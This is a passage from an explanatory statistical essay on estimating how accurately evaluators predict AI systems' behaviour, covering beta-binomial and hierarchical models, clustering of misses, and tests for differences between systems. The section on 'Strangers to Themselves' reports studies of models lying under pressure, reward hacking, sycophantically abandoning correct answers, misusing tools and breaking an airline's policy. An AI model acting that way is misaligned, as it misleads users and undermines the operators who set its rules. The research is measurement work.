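All the forecasters so far are programs, but people also form expectations about AI systems, often from the systems' explanations of themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measured the accuracy of such expectations in a user study. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on a question, first without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

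The participants' accuracy was 61.4 per cent without the explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate, so a reader who judged the participants by their confidence would have trusted them more with little reason to.

Accuracy differed widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. Without explanations, participants were right 76 per cent of the time when the variation changed the context or wording, but only 36 per cent of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original question. With explanations, the second figure was 40 per cent, which is still worse than guessing for yes/no answers.

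Calculating a posterior from these percentages requires the number of predictions behind them, and even then the trials would be far from independent. Each participant made several predictions, and someone who misunderstands how GPT-4 responds to a reversed assumption will probably be wrong on most questions of that type. The study also covers predictions about only one system, from 2023. It is reasonable evidence that explanations can inflate confidence, but 61 per cent would be a poor prior for a professional evaluator's accuracy on a current system, because the participants, the questions and the system are all different.

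## What goes wrong when some systems are easier to predict than others

The beta-binomial model assumes that an evaluator has the same accuracy, θ, on every forecast in its record. This assumption fails if the evaluator is right 95 per cent of the time about one system and 55 per cent about another. Using the evaluator's average accuracy can still give correct answers to some questions, but it gives badly wrong answers to others.

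### Why predictability differs

Many AI systems respond differently to the same request because they choose their words partly at random. Suppose a system does X with probability q on each run. A forecast of X is right with probability q, and a forecast of not-X with probability 1 − q, so even an evaluator who knows q exactly cannot predict a single run correctly with probability above max(q, 1 − q). At q = 0.55, the limit is 0.55. The limit over several requests is the average of their individual limits. If a system always refuses six requests out of ten and refuses each of the other four half the time, the limit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

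This limit applies only to single runs. If q = 0.6, a forecast that the system will do X in at least 50 of the next 100 runs is right about 98 per cent of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of randomness in AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The researchers run each task several times, estimate the success rate p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If a single task scores C, forecasts of whether the agent will succeed can be right at most (1 + √C)/2 of the time. An average score over many tasks gives only a range for the average limit, from (1 + C)/2 to (1 + √C)/2. With an average score of 0.5, the limit is 0.75 if the outcome is certain on half the tasks and a coin flip on the rest, but about 0.85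 if the agent succeeds about 85 per cent of the time on every task.

As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably or at random. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time. One always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task. An evaluator who knew both agents well could predict the first perfectly, but would be right about the second only 80 per cent of the time. The consistency score is 1 for the first agent and 0.36 for the second. With few runs, though, the score is too high. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average over five runs, instead of 0, and every agent scores 1 on a single run.

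Agents differ considerably in how random they are. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 108 professional tasks, repeating each task five times and sorting the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the agent, the result varied between runs on 18 to 46 per cent of the tasks. The share of tasks with some randomness is probably higher, because an agent that passes a task 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails has a 59 per cent chance of getting the same result in all five runs.

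A better-informed evaluator may be able to predict some of this variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three possible sources: randomness in the agent and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. If an evaluator can read the agent's plan before forecasting, the relevant q is the probability of X given that plan. The evaluator may then exceed the accuracy limit for someone who knows only how often the agent does X overall.

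Unfamiliar behaviour is also harder to predict. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, all released by early 2025. Each predictor forecasts whether its model will answer a question correctly, using ratings of how much knowledge, reasoning and so on the question demands. Its score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 on benchmarks covered by the training data, and from 0.68 to 0.83 on benchmarks withheld entirely from training.

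The ranking of the models by predictability also changed. OpenAI's o1 was easier to predict than GPT-3.5 Turbo on familiar benchmarks (0.85 against 0.81), but harder on unfamiliar ones (0.71 against 0.78). Ranking them by the share of correct predictions would give yet another order, because the models fail at different rates. Always predicting failure would be right 90 per cent of the time for Babbage-002, the weakest model, and 59 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

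Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores pairs, each consisting of a language model and a program that predicts when the model will answer correctly. It combined 41 models with 12 such programs, which used only the text of the question. Most pairs did little better than guessing. For the most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, some programs' predictions were substantially more useful than others'. A system that seems unpredictable to an evaluator may therefore be easier to predict with a different method.

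### How much of a model's behaviour is its own

An evaluator who has studied many AI systems can forecast a new one by assuming that it will behave like the others. How well this works depends on the behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared fifteen prediction methods on nine evaluations of behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested six small or medium-sized models once each and three leading models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

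Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject after the user disagreed. A method predicts this rate for each subject. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so it scores well if it identifies the subjects in which the model abandons correct answers most often.

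The best method forecasts a model's rate using only the average rate of the other models under the same condition. Its correlation averaged +0.53, but varied widely between evaluations. It was +0.89 for reward hacking, which here means choosing an answer the model believes is wrong to earn more points. It was −0.09 for a test of whether an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy when a customer keeps pushing. By model, the correlation ranged from +0.35 for Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning to +0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning.

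Blandfort and Pawar use these correlations to estimate how much of the variation between conditions is specific to each model. If r is the correlation with the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the model-specific share is

1 − (r/c)²

For instance, with r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 0.44. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on knowledge questions, because the models mostly did badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for misuse of tools under pressure, and 0.97 for breaking airline policy. General knowledge of how AI systems behave would make an evaluator look skilled on the knowledge questions but would be nearly useless on the airline test.

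Asking the target model about itself revealed little that was specific to it. When it had only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behaviour had a correlation of +0.04 with what it did. The correlation rose to +0.19 when it saw its measured rates under other conditions, and to +0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. A different model that read the same measured rates did better, at +0.28. When the other models predicted their own behaviour from the exact questions, the average of their answers also correlated more strongly with the target model's behaviour (+0.35) than its own answers did. An evaluator therefore benefits from seeing the questions and past results, but can expect little more from interviewing the system.

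The most extreme figures are uncertain. The airline test has only seven conditions, and the correlation of −0.09 had been +0.32 on the separate conditions that the researchers used for tuning. The model-specific share also depends on which other models are in the comparison. It is only an upper bound on what a model could know about itself, because a model may have stable habits that it could never report. Blandfort and Pawar use it only to rank the evaluations. They also had to leave out nine model-evaluation pairs in which the model never showed the behaviour, because correlation is undefined for a constant rate. These are the easiest cases for yes/no forecasts, since "no" is always right. The study is therefore good evidence that models differ in how well they fit a general pattern, but its correlations don't translate into hit rates.

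### When a single average is enough

An invented example makes the consequences easier to calculate. Suppose an evaluator is right 95 per cent of the time about 80 per cent of systems, and 55 per cent of the time about the other 20 per cent. Call the two groups easy and hard. The evaluator's average accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87

If someone picks a system at random from this mix and can't tell whether it is easy or hard, the probability that one forecast about it will be a hit is exactly 0.87. Pooling, which means treating the forecasts about different systems as one record, does no harm here as long as the past systems came from the same mix, with about the same number of forecasts on each.

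The average is still less useful than knowing which group the system belongs to. A reader who gives every forecast a 0.87 probability of being correct has an expected Brier score of 0.1131. A reader who knows the group, and so uses 0.95 or 0.55, has an expected score of 0.0875. The difference of 0.0256 is the variance of the evaluator's accuracy across systems.

### A precise estimate that fits no system

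If 87 out of 100 forecasts are hits, the pooled posterior under a uniform prior has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.79 to 0.92. With 8,700 hits out of 10,000, the interval narrows to within 0.007 of 0.87. The evaluator's accuracy on any particular system is still either 0.95 or 0.55, both far outside the narrower interval.

More forecasts don't help, because the pooled model assumes that accuracy is the same for every system. Its prior spreads probability over the possible values of θ but gives none to θ varying between systems. As the record grows, the posterior therefore concentrates more tightly around the single value that best fits the total.

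Relying on the pooled figure can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company lets a system run unsupervised only if the evaluator's forecasts about it are at least 90 per cent accurate. The pooled figure is below 90 per cent, so the company would supervise every system, even though the evaluator meets the standard on four out of five. If the company lowered the standard to 80 per cent, it would supervise none of them, even those for which the evaluator's forecasts are barely better than chance.

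### How the better forecaster can look worse

A forecaster's pooled hit rate depends on both its skill and which systems it forecasts. Suppose forecasters A and B each make 100 forecasts, A mostly for easy systems and B mostly for hard ones.

| | Easy systems | Hard systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86 of 100 |
| Forecaster B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 |

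B has the higher hit rate on both kinds of system but is 19 hits behind overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This could easily happen among evaluators if an organisation gives its hardest systems to its best people.

With uniform priors, the totals give a probability of about 0.999 that A is more accurate. A fair comparison scores both on the same mix of systems. If 80 per cent of the systems are easy and 20 per cent are hard, A's hit rates give 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and B's give 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. B would score higher on any mix that was the same for both.

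However, the evidence that B is better is weak, because B made only 20 forecasts about easy systems and A made only 10 about hard ones. With uniform priors, the probability that B is more accurate is about 0.65 on easy systems and 0.74 on hard ones. The record therefore hardly distinguishes the two forecasters, even though the totals seem decisive.

The division of systems into easy and hard also has to be based on something other than the results being compared. If someone labels a system hard because A did badly on it, A will look bad on hard systems simply because of how they were labeled. A suitable division may not exist, because a system that is easy for one evaluator can be hard for another who uses different methods. Having both evaluators forecast the same systems avoids the problem.

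The same problem affects Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of models, though less severely. The other models' average predicted DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning best and Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning worst. But DeepSeek has no score on the airline policy test or the demographic bias test, the two evaluations with the highest model-specific shares, while Claude has scores on both. The correlations average about 0.61 across the evaluations DeepSeek completed and 0.52 across those Claude completed, so the different sets account for perhaps 0.09 of the 0.36 gap between the two models. Since most of the gap remains, the models probably do differ in how closely they follow the general pattern.

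### Why misses come in clusters

A miss makes it more likely that the system is hard to predict, and therefore that the next forecast about it will also miss. In the example with 80 per cent easy systems, the overall chance of a miss is 0.13. Hard systems account for 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 of that 0.13, so after one miss the probability that the system is hard rises from 0.20 to 0.09/0.13, or 0.69. The probability that the next forecast about it is a hit falls from 0.87 to 0.67.

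The chance that the first three forecasts about a randomly chosen system are all misses is

0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.45³ ≈ 0.018

If the evaluator had an accuracy of 0.87 on every system, the chance of three forecasts about the same system all being wrong would be 0.13³, or about 0.002. Anyone who relies on at least one of the three being right is therefore about eight times as likely to be let down as you would calculate from the pooled accuracy. The table gives the probabilities of some other outcomes.

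| Outcome for one randomly chosen system | Accuracy 0.95 or 0.55 | Accuracy 0.87 on every system |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast is a miss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Two misses in a row | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Three misses in a row | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| At least five misses in ten forecasts | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Ten hits in a row | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Long runs of correct forecasts are also more common than the pooled accuracy implies. Nearly half of all systems would produce a perfect score over ten forecasts. Such a score is strong evidence that that system is easy to predict, but a reader who already knows what share of systems are easy learns nothing from it about the next system.

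The mathematics is the same as for an evaluator with one unknown accuracy, θ, where uncertainty about θ also makes long runs more likely. In that case, a longer record can remove the uncertainty because there is only one θ to learn. But when systems differ in difficulty, misses still cluster even if the reader knows the exact proportions of easy and hard systems and the evaluator's accuracy on each.

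### How many forecasts a record is worth

Because results on the same system tend to agree, a second forecast about it adds less information about the evaluator's average accuracy than a forecast about a new system would. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly they agree. It is the correlation between the hits of two forecasts about the same system. If p is the average accuracy, two such hits have a covariance of E[θ²] − p², which is the variance of θ across systems. Dividing it by the variance of a single hit gives

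ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)] = 0.0256 / 0.1131 ≈ 0.226

Now suppose the evaluator makes n forecasts in total, k on each system, and that the systems come from the mix independently. Every hit is then correlated with k − 1 others, so the variance of the total number of hits is

n p(1 − p) [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If all the forecasts were independent, the variance would be only n p(1 − p). This excess variation is called overdispersion. It means that the record estimates the average accuracy only as precisely as a smaller number of independent forecasts would. That effective number is

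n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For 100 forecasts on ten systems, this is 100/(1 + 9 × 0.226), or about 33. The table shows other ways to divide 100 forecasts.

| Systems | Forecasts per system | Effective number | Standard deviation of the overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 2 | 82 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 5 | 52 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 10 | 33 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.163 |

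Additional forecasts on the same systems soon add almost no information about the forecaster's overall accuracy. As k grows, the effective number of forecasts approaches the number of systems divided by ρ, which is 44 for ten systems. Even a million forecasts would not raise the effective number above 44, because the ten systems may not be typical of the mix. There is an 11 per cent chance that none of them is hard, in which case the evaluator's hit rate will settle near 0.95, and a 12 per cent chance that at least four are hard, in which case it will settle near 0.79 or lower.

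The invented record of 80 hits in 100 also covers ten systems. If its ρ were the same as in this example, the standard deviation for the evaluator's average accuracy would be about 0.07, instead of the 0.040 from the pooled posterior. The evaluator's accuracy on the next system would be even more uncertain, because it may not be close to the average.

The same formula applies when forecasts share something other than a system, such as a task. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of 82 per cent of 269 changes to machine-learning programs, but the programs covered only eight tasks, with about 34 changes per task. If results within a task had a correlation of just 0.1, the 269 predictions would be as informative as about 63 independent ones, and the 95 per cent interval for accuracy would widen from roughly 77–86 per cent to 71–90 per cent. The true correlation is unknown.

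The effective number matters for estimating the average over all systems. Someone who wants to know how well the evaluator predicts one system should still ask for more forecasts about that system, since those are the most direct evidence.

### One forecast per system

With one forecast on each of 100 systems, the effective number of forecasts is the full 100. This design is ideal for estimating average accuracy, but the total contains no information about whether some systems are easier to predict than others.

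If an evaluator draws a system at random from the mix and makes one forecast about it, the forecast is a hit with probability 0.87. Results for separate random draws are independent, so the number of hits across 100 systems follows the binomial formula with θ = 0.87. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.87 on every system would have the same probability of producing any given list of hits and misses. A perfect binomial fit is therefore no evidence that all systems are equally predictable.

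A mixture of easy and hard systems does not make the total more variable. A single result can only be 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), whatever the distribution of θ. If the sample always contained exactly 80 easy systems and 20 hard ones, the total would vary slightly less than the binomial formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 2.96 hits instead of 3.36.

The difference appears only when someone uses the evaluator in another way. Suppose it made one forecast on each of 100 systems and got 87 right, and a company now asks it for 100 forecasts about a single new system. If all systems were equally predictable, it would be extremely unlikely to get fewer than 70 right. With the mix of easy and hard systems, the chance is about one in five, because the new system may be hard. Detecting this risk beforehand would have required at least two forecasts on some of the first 100 systems.

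## Testing for differences between systems and modelling them

The obvious way to check a pooled accuracy is to break the record down by system. The invented evaluator made ten forecasts on each of ten systems, and its hits per system were 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 4, for a total of 80. Counts based on only ten forecasts would vary even if the evaluator were equally accurate on every system, so the first step is to calculate how much variation a single shared θ would produce.

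### Comparing the spread with chance

With a shared θ of 0.8, each count would have a variance of 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The standard test divides the squared deviations from the mean count by this variance. For counts xᵢ out of n, with mean x̄, the statistic is

X² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / [x̄(1 − x̄/n)]

Hoel (1947) called it "familiar" in *Discriminating Between Binomial Distributions*. Here the squared deviations add up to 32, so X² is 32/1.6 = 20. If the evaluator had the same accuracy on every system, X² would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of systems. It would then average about 9 and exceed 20 about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.018).

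This is fairly good evidence that some systems are harder for the evaluator than others, but half of the 32 comes from the system with 4 hits. Without it, X² is 10.8 on 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.21), and the other nine counts look much like what a single accuracy would produce.

The chi-square approximation is unreliable when the average number of hits or misses per system is small, and here there are only two misses per system on average. Dealing the 20 misses at random among the 100 forecasts many times, and counting how often X² reaches 20, avoids the approximation. For this record, X² reaches 20 in about 2 per cent of the deals, again giving a p-value of about 0.02.

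If the systems have different numbers of forecasts, a related statistic is more convenient. Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived tests designed to detect beta-binomial variation and showed that they are close relatives of the variance test above. With nᵢ forecasts on system i and an overall hit rate of p̂, Tarone's statistic is

z = [Σ(xᵢ − nᵢp̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) − Σnᵢ] / √(2Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1))

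For the invented record, z is (200 − 100)/42.4, or 2.36. A standard normal variable exceeds that value 0.9 per cent of the time, half as often as the shuffled records reach an X² of 20. With only ten systems, the shuffling is more trustworthy because the true distribution of z has a longer upper tail than the normal.

### Comparing two models, and simulating new records

One can also compare how probable the record is under two models. In the binomial model, accuracy is the same for all systems, while in the beta-binomial model, each system's accuracy is drawn from a beta distribution. The earlier formula for the probability of an evaluator's next hits then gives the probability of the number of hits on a system, but the beta distribution now describes differences between systems instead of uncertainty about one θ. The best-fitting binomial has θ = 0.8. The best-fitting beta-binomial has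 α ≈ 6.9 and β ≈ 1.7, and makes the record 5.2 times as probable as the best-fitting binomial does.

The beta-binomial is guaranteed to fit at least as well as the binomial, because it has an extra parameter and includes the binomial as a limiting case. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 5.2 is 3.3, which one would normally compare with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. But the binomial lies at the edge of the beta-binomial family, where the concentration is infinite, so the correct p-value is about half the usual one, or roughly 0.035. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the variance test gave.

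A posterior predictive check compares features of the real record with those of simulated records. To simulate a record, the reader draws an accuracy from the pooled posterior, Beta(81, 21), and generates ten new counts with that accuracy. Over thousands of repetitions, about 2 per cent of simulated records have an X² of 20 or more, about 9 per cent include a system with 4 hits or fewer, and roughly 30 per cent include at least two perfect scores. So the worst system and the perfect scores are each unremarkable, and only the overall spread looks suspicious. It is best to choose the feature beforehand, because a reader who tries many will eventually find one that looks odd.

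### How often the tests miss real differences

All these tests have low power when there are few systems or few forecasts on each. Suppose the intraclass correlation ρ were 0.14, which would make the standard deviation of the evaluator's accuracy across systems about 0.15. Ten forecasts on each of ten systems would then give p < 0.05 only about half the time. With ten forecasts on each of five systems, the chance would be little more than a third, and with three forecasts on each of ten systems, roughly one in ten. A rough way to calculate the power is to multiply the chi-square distribution by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the counts, where n is the number of forecasts on each system.

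The chi-square test works poorly when there are too few forecasts on each system, even if there are many systems. *Testing homogeneity of proportions from sparse binomial data* (2017) proposes tests for this situation. In one of its simulations, the chi-square test detected moderate differences 6 per cent of the time, while one of the new tests detected them 49 per cent of the time. The chi-square test was also more likely to give a significant result when there were no differences (7.3 per cent) than when there were small ones (2.6 per cent).

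A non-significant p-value is therefore a poor reason to pool the systems. Assuming a single accuracy can make intervals much too narrow, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found for a different kind of clustered data, repeated ratings of the same answer by a language model. On one benchmark, the binomial model's 95 per cent intervals for the rate at which the rater accepted wrong answers missed the true rate in all 21 settings. The beta-binomial model's intervals were about twelve times as wide and contained the true rate in 19. On a harder benchmark they contained it in only 12 of 21, so allowing for clustering helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that 95 per cent intervals will contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

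### The hierarchical model

The alternative to testing is to assume from the start that accuracies may differ and to estimate by how much. The hierarchical beta-binomial model has two levels:

1. Each system j has an accuracy θⱼ, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β that all the systems share.
2. The number of hits on system j is binomial with that accuracy.

The reader estimates α and β from the ten counts, rather than fixing them in advance like the priors for a single record. The distribution is easier to understand in terms of its mean, μ, and its concentration, κ. The variance of accuracy between systems is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), so ρ = 1/(κ + 1). When κ is large, the systems have nearly the same accuracy.

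One can estimate ρ by hand with the method of moments, which sets the observed variance equal to its formula. The variance of the ten counts is 32/9, or 3.56. In the model it should be

n μ(1 − μ) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 1.6 × (1 + 9ρ)

Solving for ρ gives 0.136. The concentration is 1/0.136 − 1, or about 6.4, and splitting it in the ratio 8 to 2 gives α ≈ 5.1 and β ≈ 1.3.

Beta(5.1, 1.3) is then the prior for every system, and each system's own results update it. The estimate for a system with s hits in ten is (5.1 + s)/(6.4 + 10).

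| Hits out of ten | Number of systems | Hit rate | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

This method, called partial pooling, moves every estimate 39 per cent of the way from the system's own hit rate to the common mean, because the prior counts as 6.4 forecasts and the system's own record as ten. The estimates are still rough. If we treat α and β as known, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.78 for the system with 4 hits, and from about 0.76 to almost 1 for a system with a perfect score.

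#### A check with baseball players

Moving every estimate towards the mean is sensible because the most extreme counts are usually due partly to luck. A tutorial for Stan, a program for Bayesian modelling, illustrates this with data on 18 baseball players that Efron and Morris published in 1975. The data give each player's batting record for his first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season and for the rest of the season, so readers can check the early estimates against later results.

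Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, 0.400, and then batted 0.346. Thurman Munson batted 0.178 early on and then 0.316. Using each player's early average to predict his later one gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.069. Predicting the group's early average of 0.265 for every player reduces the error to 0.040, and partial pooling, with ρ estimated by moments as above, reduces it slightly further, to 0.038.

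The early averages vary barely more than they would by chance, so partial pooling gives a player's own average a weight of only 0.11. In hindsight, the best weight would have been 0.15. The corresponding weight for the evaluator's ten systems is 0.61 because their counts are much more spread out, even though each system has far fewer trials.

#### A system with no record

The expected accuracy on a new system from the same population is still 0.80, as in the pooled analysis, but the uncertainty is much larger. The standard deviation of Beta(5.1, 1.3) is about 0.15, or about 0.16 after allowing for uncertainty about the mean, compared with 0.04 for the pooled posterior. The new system's accuracy has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.44 to 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the pooled θ, and there is an 11 per cent chance that it is below 0.6.

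More forecasts on the same ten systems would narrow the intervals for those systems but would do much less for an eleventh. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar distinction to save money in tests of language models. The testers stop repeating a question once its interval is narrow enough, and they skip the remaining questions once the interval for the whole benchmark is narrow enough. Someone who commissions forecasts could likewise set one target interval width for each system and another for the population of systems.

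### Why the prior on α and β matters

The calculations so far use a single value of κ, but ten systems provide very little information about κ. We can see this by fixing the mean at 0.8 and trying other values. The second column in this table gives the probability of the record divided by its maximum, which occurs at κ ≈ 8.6.

| Concentration κ | Relative probability of the record | Estimate after 4 of 10 | Estimate after 10 of 10 | Standard deviation for a new system |
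|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 6.4 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Infinite | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Concentrations of 4 and 32 fit the record almost equally well, but they imply quite different accuracies for the worst system. The forecaster's accuracy on a new system is also more than twice as uncertain with a concentration of 4 as with 32.

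A full Bayesian analysis averages over these possibilities, which requires a prior on the mean and on κ. The prior on κ has to favour smaller values. With a flat prior, the posterior would have infinite area, because the relative probability of the record never falls below 0.19 however large κ becomes.

The Stan tutorial uses a uniform prior on the mean and, for the concentration κ, a density proportional to κ^−2.5 above 1, for which it cites a textbook by Andrew Gelman and colleagues. With these priors, the posterior median of κ for the invented record is between 3 and 4. A prior on κ that falls more slowly, proportional to κ^−1.5, gives a median of about 6, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to more than 100. Neither prior on κ is unreasonable, and with several hundred systems the choice would hardly matter. With ten, it shifts the estimates about as much as a few more forecasts per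 system might.

Outside evidence is therefore valuable. If other evaluators have made forecasts about many systems, the variation in their records gives some idea of κ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of model for a language model's reliability on different kinds of task, with a gamma prior on the concentration. A gamma prior is easy to adjust to outside evidence. Without such evidence, it is more honest to report results for two or three priors than for one.

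### Using known features of the systems

The basic model treats a system's accuracy as a random draw, even when the reader knows something that would help to predict it. Suppose that five of the ten systems can use software tools, and the evaluator scored 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4 hits on these and 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8 on the others. The hit rates are 68 and 92 per cent. A forecast about an eleventh system deserves less trust if that system can use tools, but the common mean of 0.80 does not show this.

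The extended model lets the mean depend on the feature:

log[μ/(1 − μ)] = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the system uses tools, otherwise 0)

The log-odds on the left can take any value, so the predicted mean stays between 0 and 1. Accuracy still varies among systems with the same feature, and the beta distribution describes this variation as before, but there is less of it. In the example, X² calculated within the two groups is 10.6 on 8 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.22), so the tools could account for most of the excess spread.

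We have to judge the feature's effect against the variation between systems. Comparing 46 hits out of 50 with 34 out of 50 gives p ≈ 0.002 if we treat the forecasts as independent, but 0.03 if we treat the ten systems as the units. Even 0.03 is too low if somebody searched for a feature that separates the good counts from the bad after seeing the results, because there are 126 ways to split ten systems into two groups of five.

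Adding systems usually helps more here than adding forecasts per system. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (2016) simulated behavioural experiments in which each subject performs several yes/no trials. When the subjects differed strongly, raising the number of trials per subject from 8 to 15 increased the chance of detecting an effect by about 4 percentage points, while raising the number of subjects from 16 to 24 increased it by about 8 points.

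A feature can also affect how much accuracy varies between systems. For example, an evaluator might be consistently good on systems without tools but erratic on those with them. *Modeling microbial abundances and dysbiosis with beta-binomial regression* (2019) models counts of bacteria and allows known features to change both the mean and the overdispersion. In its simulations, 30 samples were enough for the standard p-values to be reliable. Ten systems are probably too few to estimate both effects at once, and a reader with a record this short should add at most one feature, chosen in advance.

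### Distinct classes of system

A single beta distribution may have the wrong shape if systems fall into separate classes that nobody has labelled, such as a large group that is easy to predict and a small one that is nearly random. A mixture of betas allows for this. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one, the distribution of accuracy is

w₁ Beta(α₁, β₁) + w₂ Beta(α₂, β₂) + …

After some forecasts about a new system, the model gives the probability that the system belongs to each class. The forecaster's estimated accuracy on that system is then an average over the classes, weighted by these probabilities.

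The invented record can't show whether such classes exist. In the best-fitting model with two accuracies, about 78 per cent of systems have an accuracy of 0.87 and the rest have 0.54. That model makes the record only 1.2 times as probable as the best single beta does. But the two models give very different probabilities for long runs of hits. The chance of 100 straight hits on a new system is about one in 100 under the single beta, which allows some systems to be almost perfectly predictable, and about one in a million under the two-class model.

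In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested beta mixtures on the results of AI systems. In their main experiment, θ is a model's chance of solving a particular problem on one attempt, so each problem corresponds to a system in the evaluator's record. They used 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts at every problem. They fitted a mixture to a few of the attempts, used it to predict quantities such as the probability that 60 attempts at a problem all succeed, and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80 attempts.

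The obvious alternative, raising each problem's success rate to the 60th power, overstates the chance of long runs because it treats a problem solved five times out of five as certain to be solved every time. The two perfect scores in the evaluator's record cause the same overstatement. Raising the ten hit rates to the 20th power and averaging them gives a 24 per cent chance of 20 straight hits on a randomly chosen system. The hierarchical model gives 13 per cent, and assuming an accuracy of 0.8 on every system gives 1 per cent.

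With five recorded attempts per problem, the mixture's average error for 60 attempts was 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points on competition mathematics, compared with 13 to 15 points for the obvious method. On 3,600 science questions, the mixture's error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7. Direct counting was more accurate than the mixture when at least as many attempts had been recorded as were being predicted, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case.

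Most of this improvement has nothing to do with distinct classes. The team allowed up to four components and chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is

−2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × log(number of problems)

A lower BIC is better, so an extra component has to improve the fit by enough to offset the penalty for its three parameters. A single beta had the lowest BIC in 95 per cent of the fits, including every fit to the science questions with five attempts per problem. For the evaluator's record, which has ten systems in place of the problems, a second component would add 6.9 to the penalty, far more than any plausible improvement in fit. The single beta also has a lower BIC than a model in which all systems share one accuracy, but only by about 1.

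BIC penalises complexity heavily, so its selection of a single class doesn't prove that there is only one, and Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the best criterion. Their benchmarks also contain only reasoning problems, whereas evaluators might face systems with more sharply divided behaviour. A mixture is worth fitting when there is an independent reason to expect classes and a record of dozens of systems. Otherwise a single beta is the better default, though its predictions for very long runs deserve some scepticism.

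### Separating skill from difficulty

None of these models separates the evaluator's skill from the difficulty of the systems. A low hit rate on one system could mean that it is erratic, or that this evaluator doesn't understand it. With several evaluators one can begin to distinguish the two, using item response models, which psychologists developed to compare students who had answered different exam questions. In the simplest version, if evaluator i has skill aᵢ and system j has difficulty dⱼ, the probability p of a hit satisfies

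log[p/(1 − p)] = aᵢ − dⱼ

An evaluator whose skill equals a system's difficulty is right half the time. Accuracy rises to 0.73 if the skill is 1 higher and to 0.88 if it is 2 higher. With a single evaluator, the model can't separate skill from difficulty, because adding the same amount to the skill and to every difficulty leaves the predicted accuracies unchanged. The evaluators also have to forecast some of the same systems, or be linked through other evaluators whose systems overlap with theirs.

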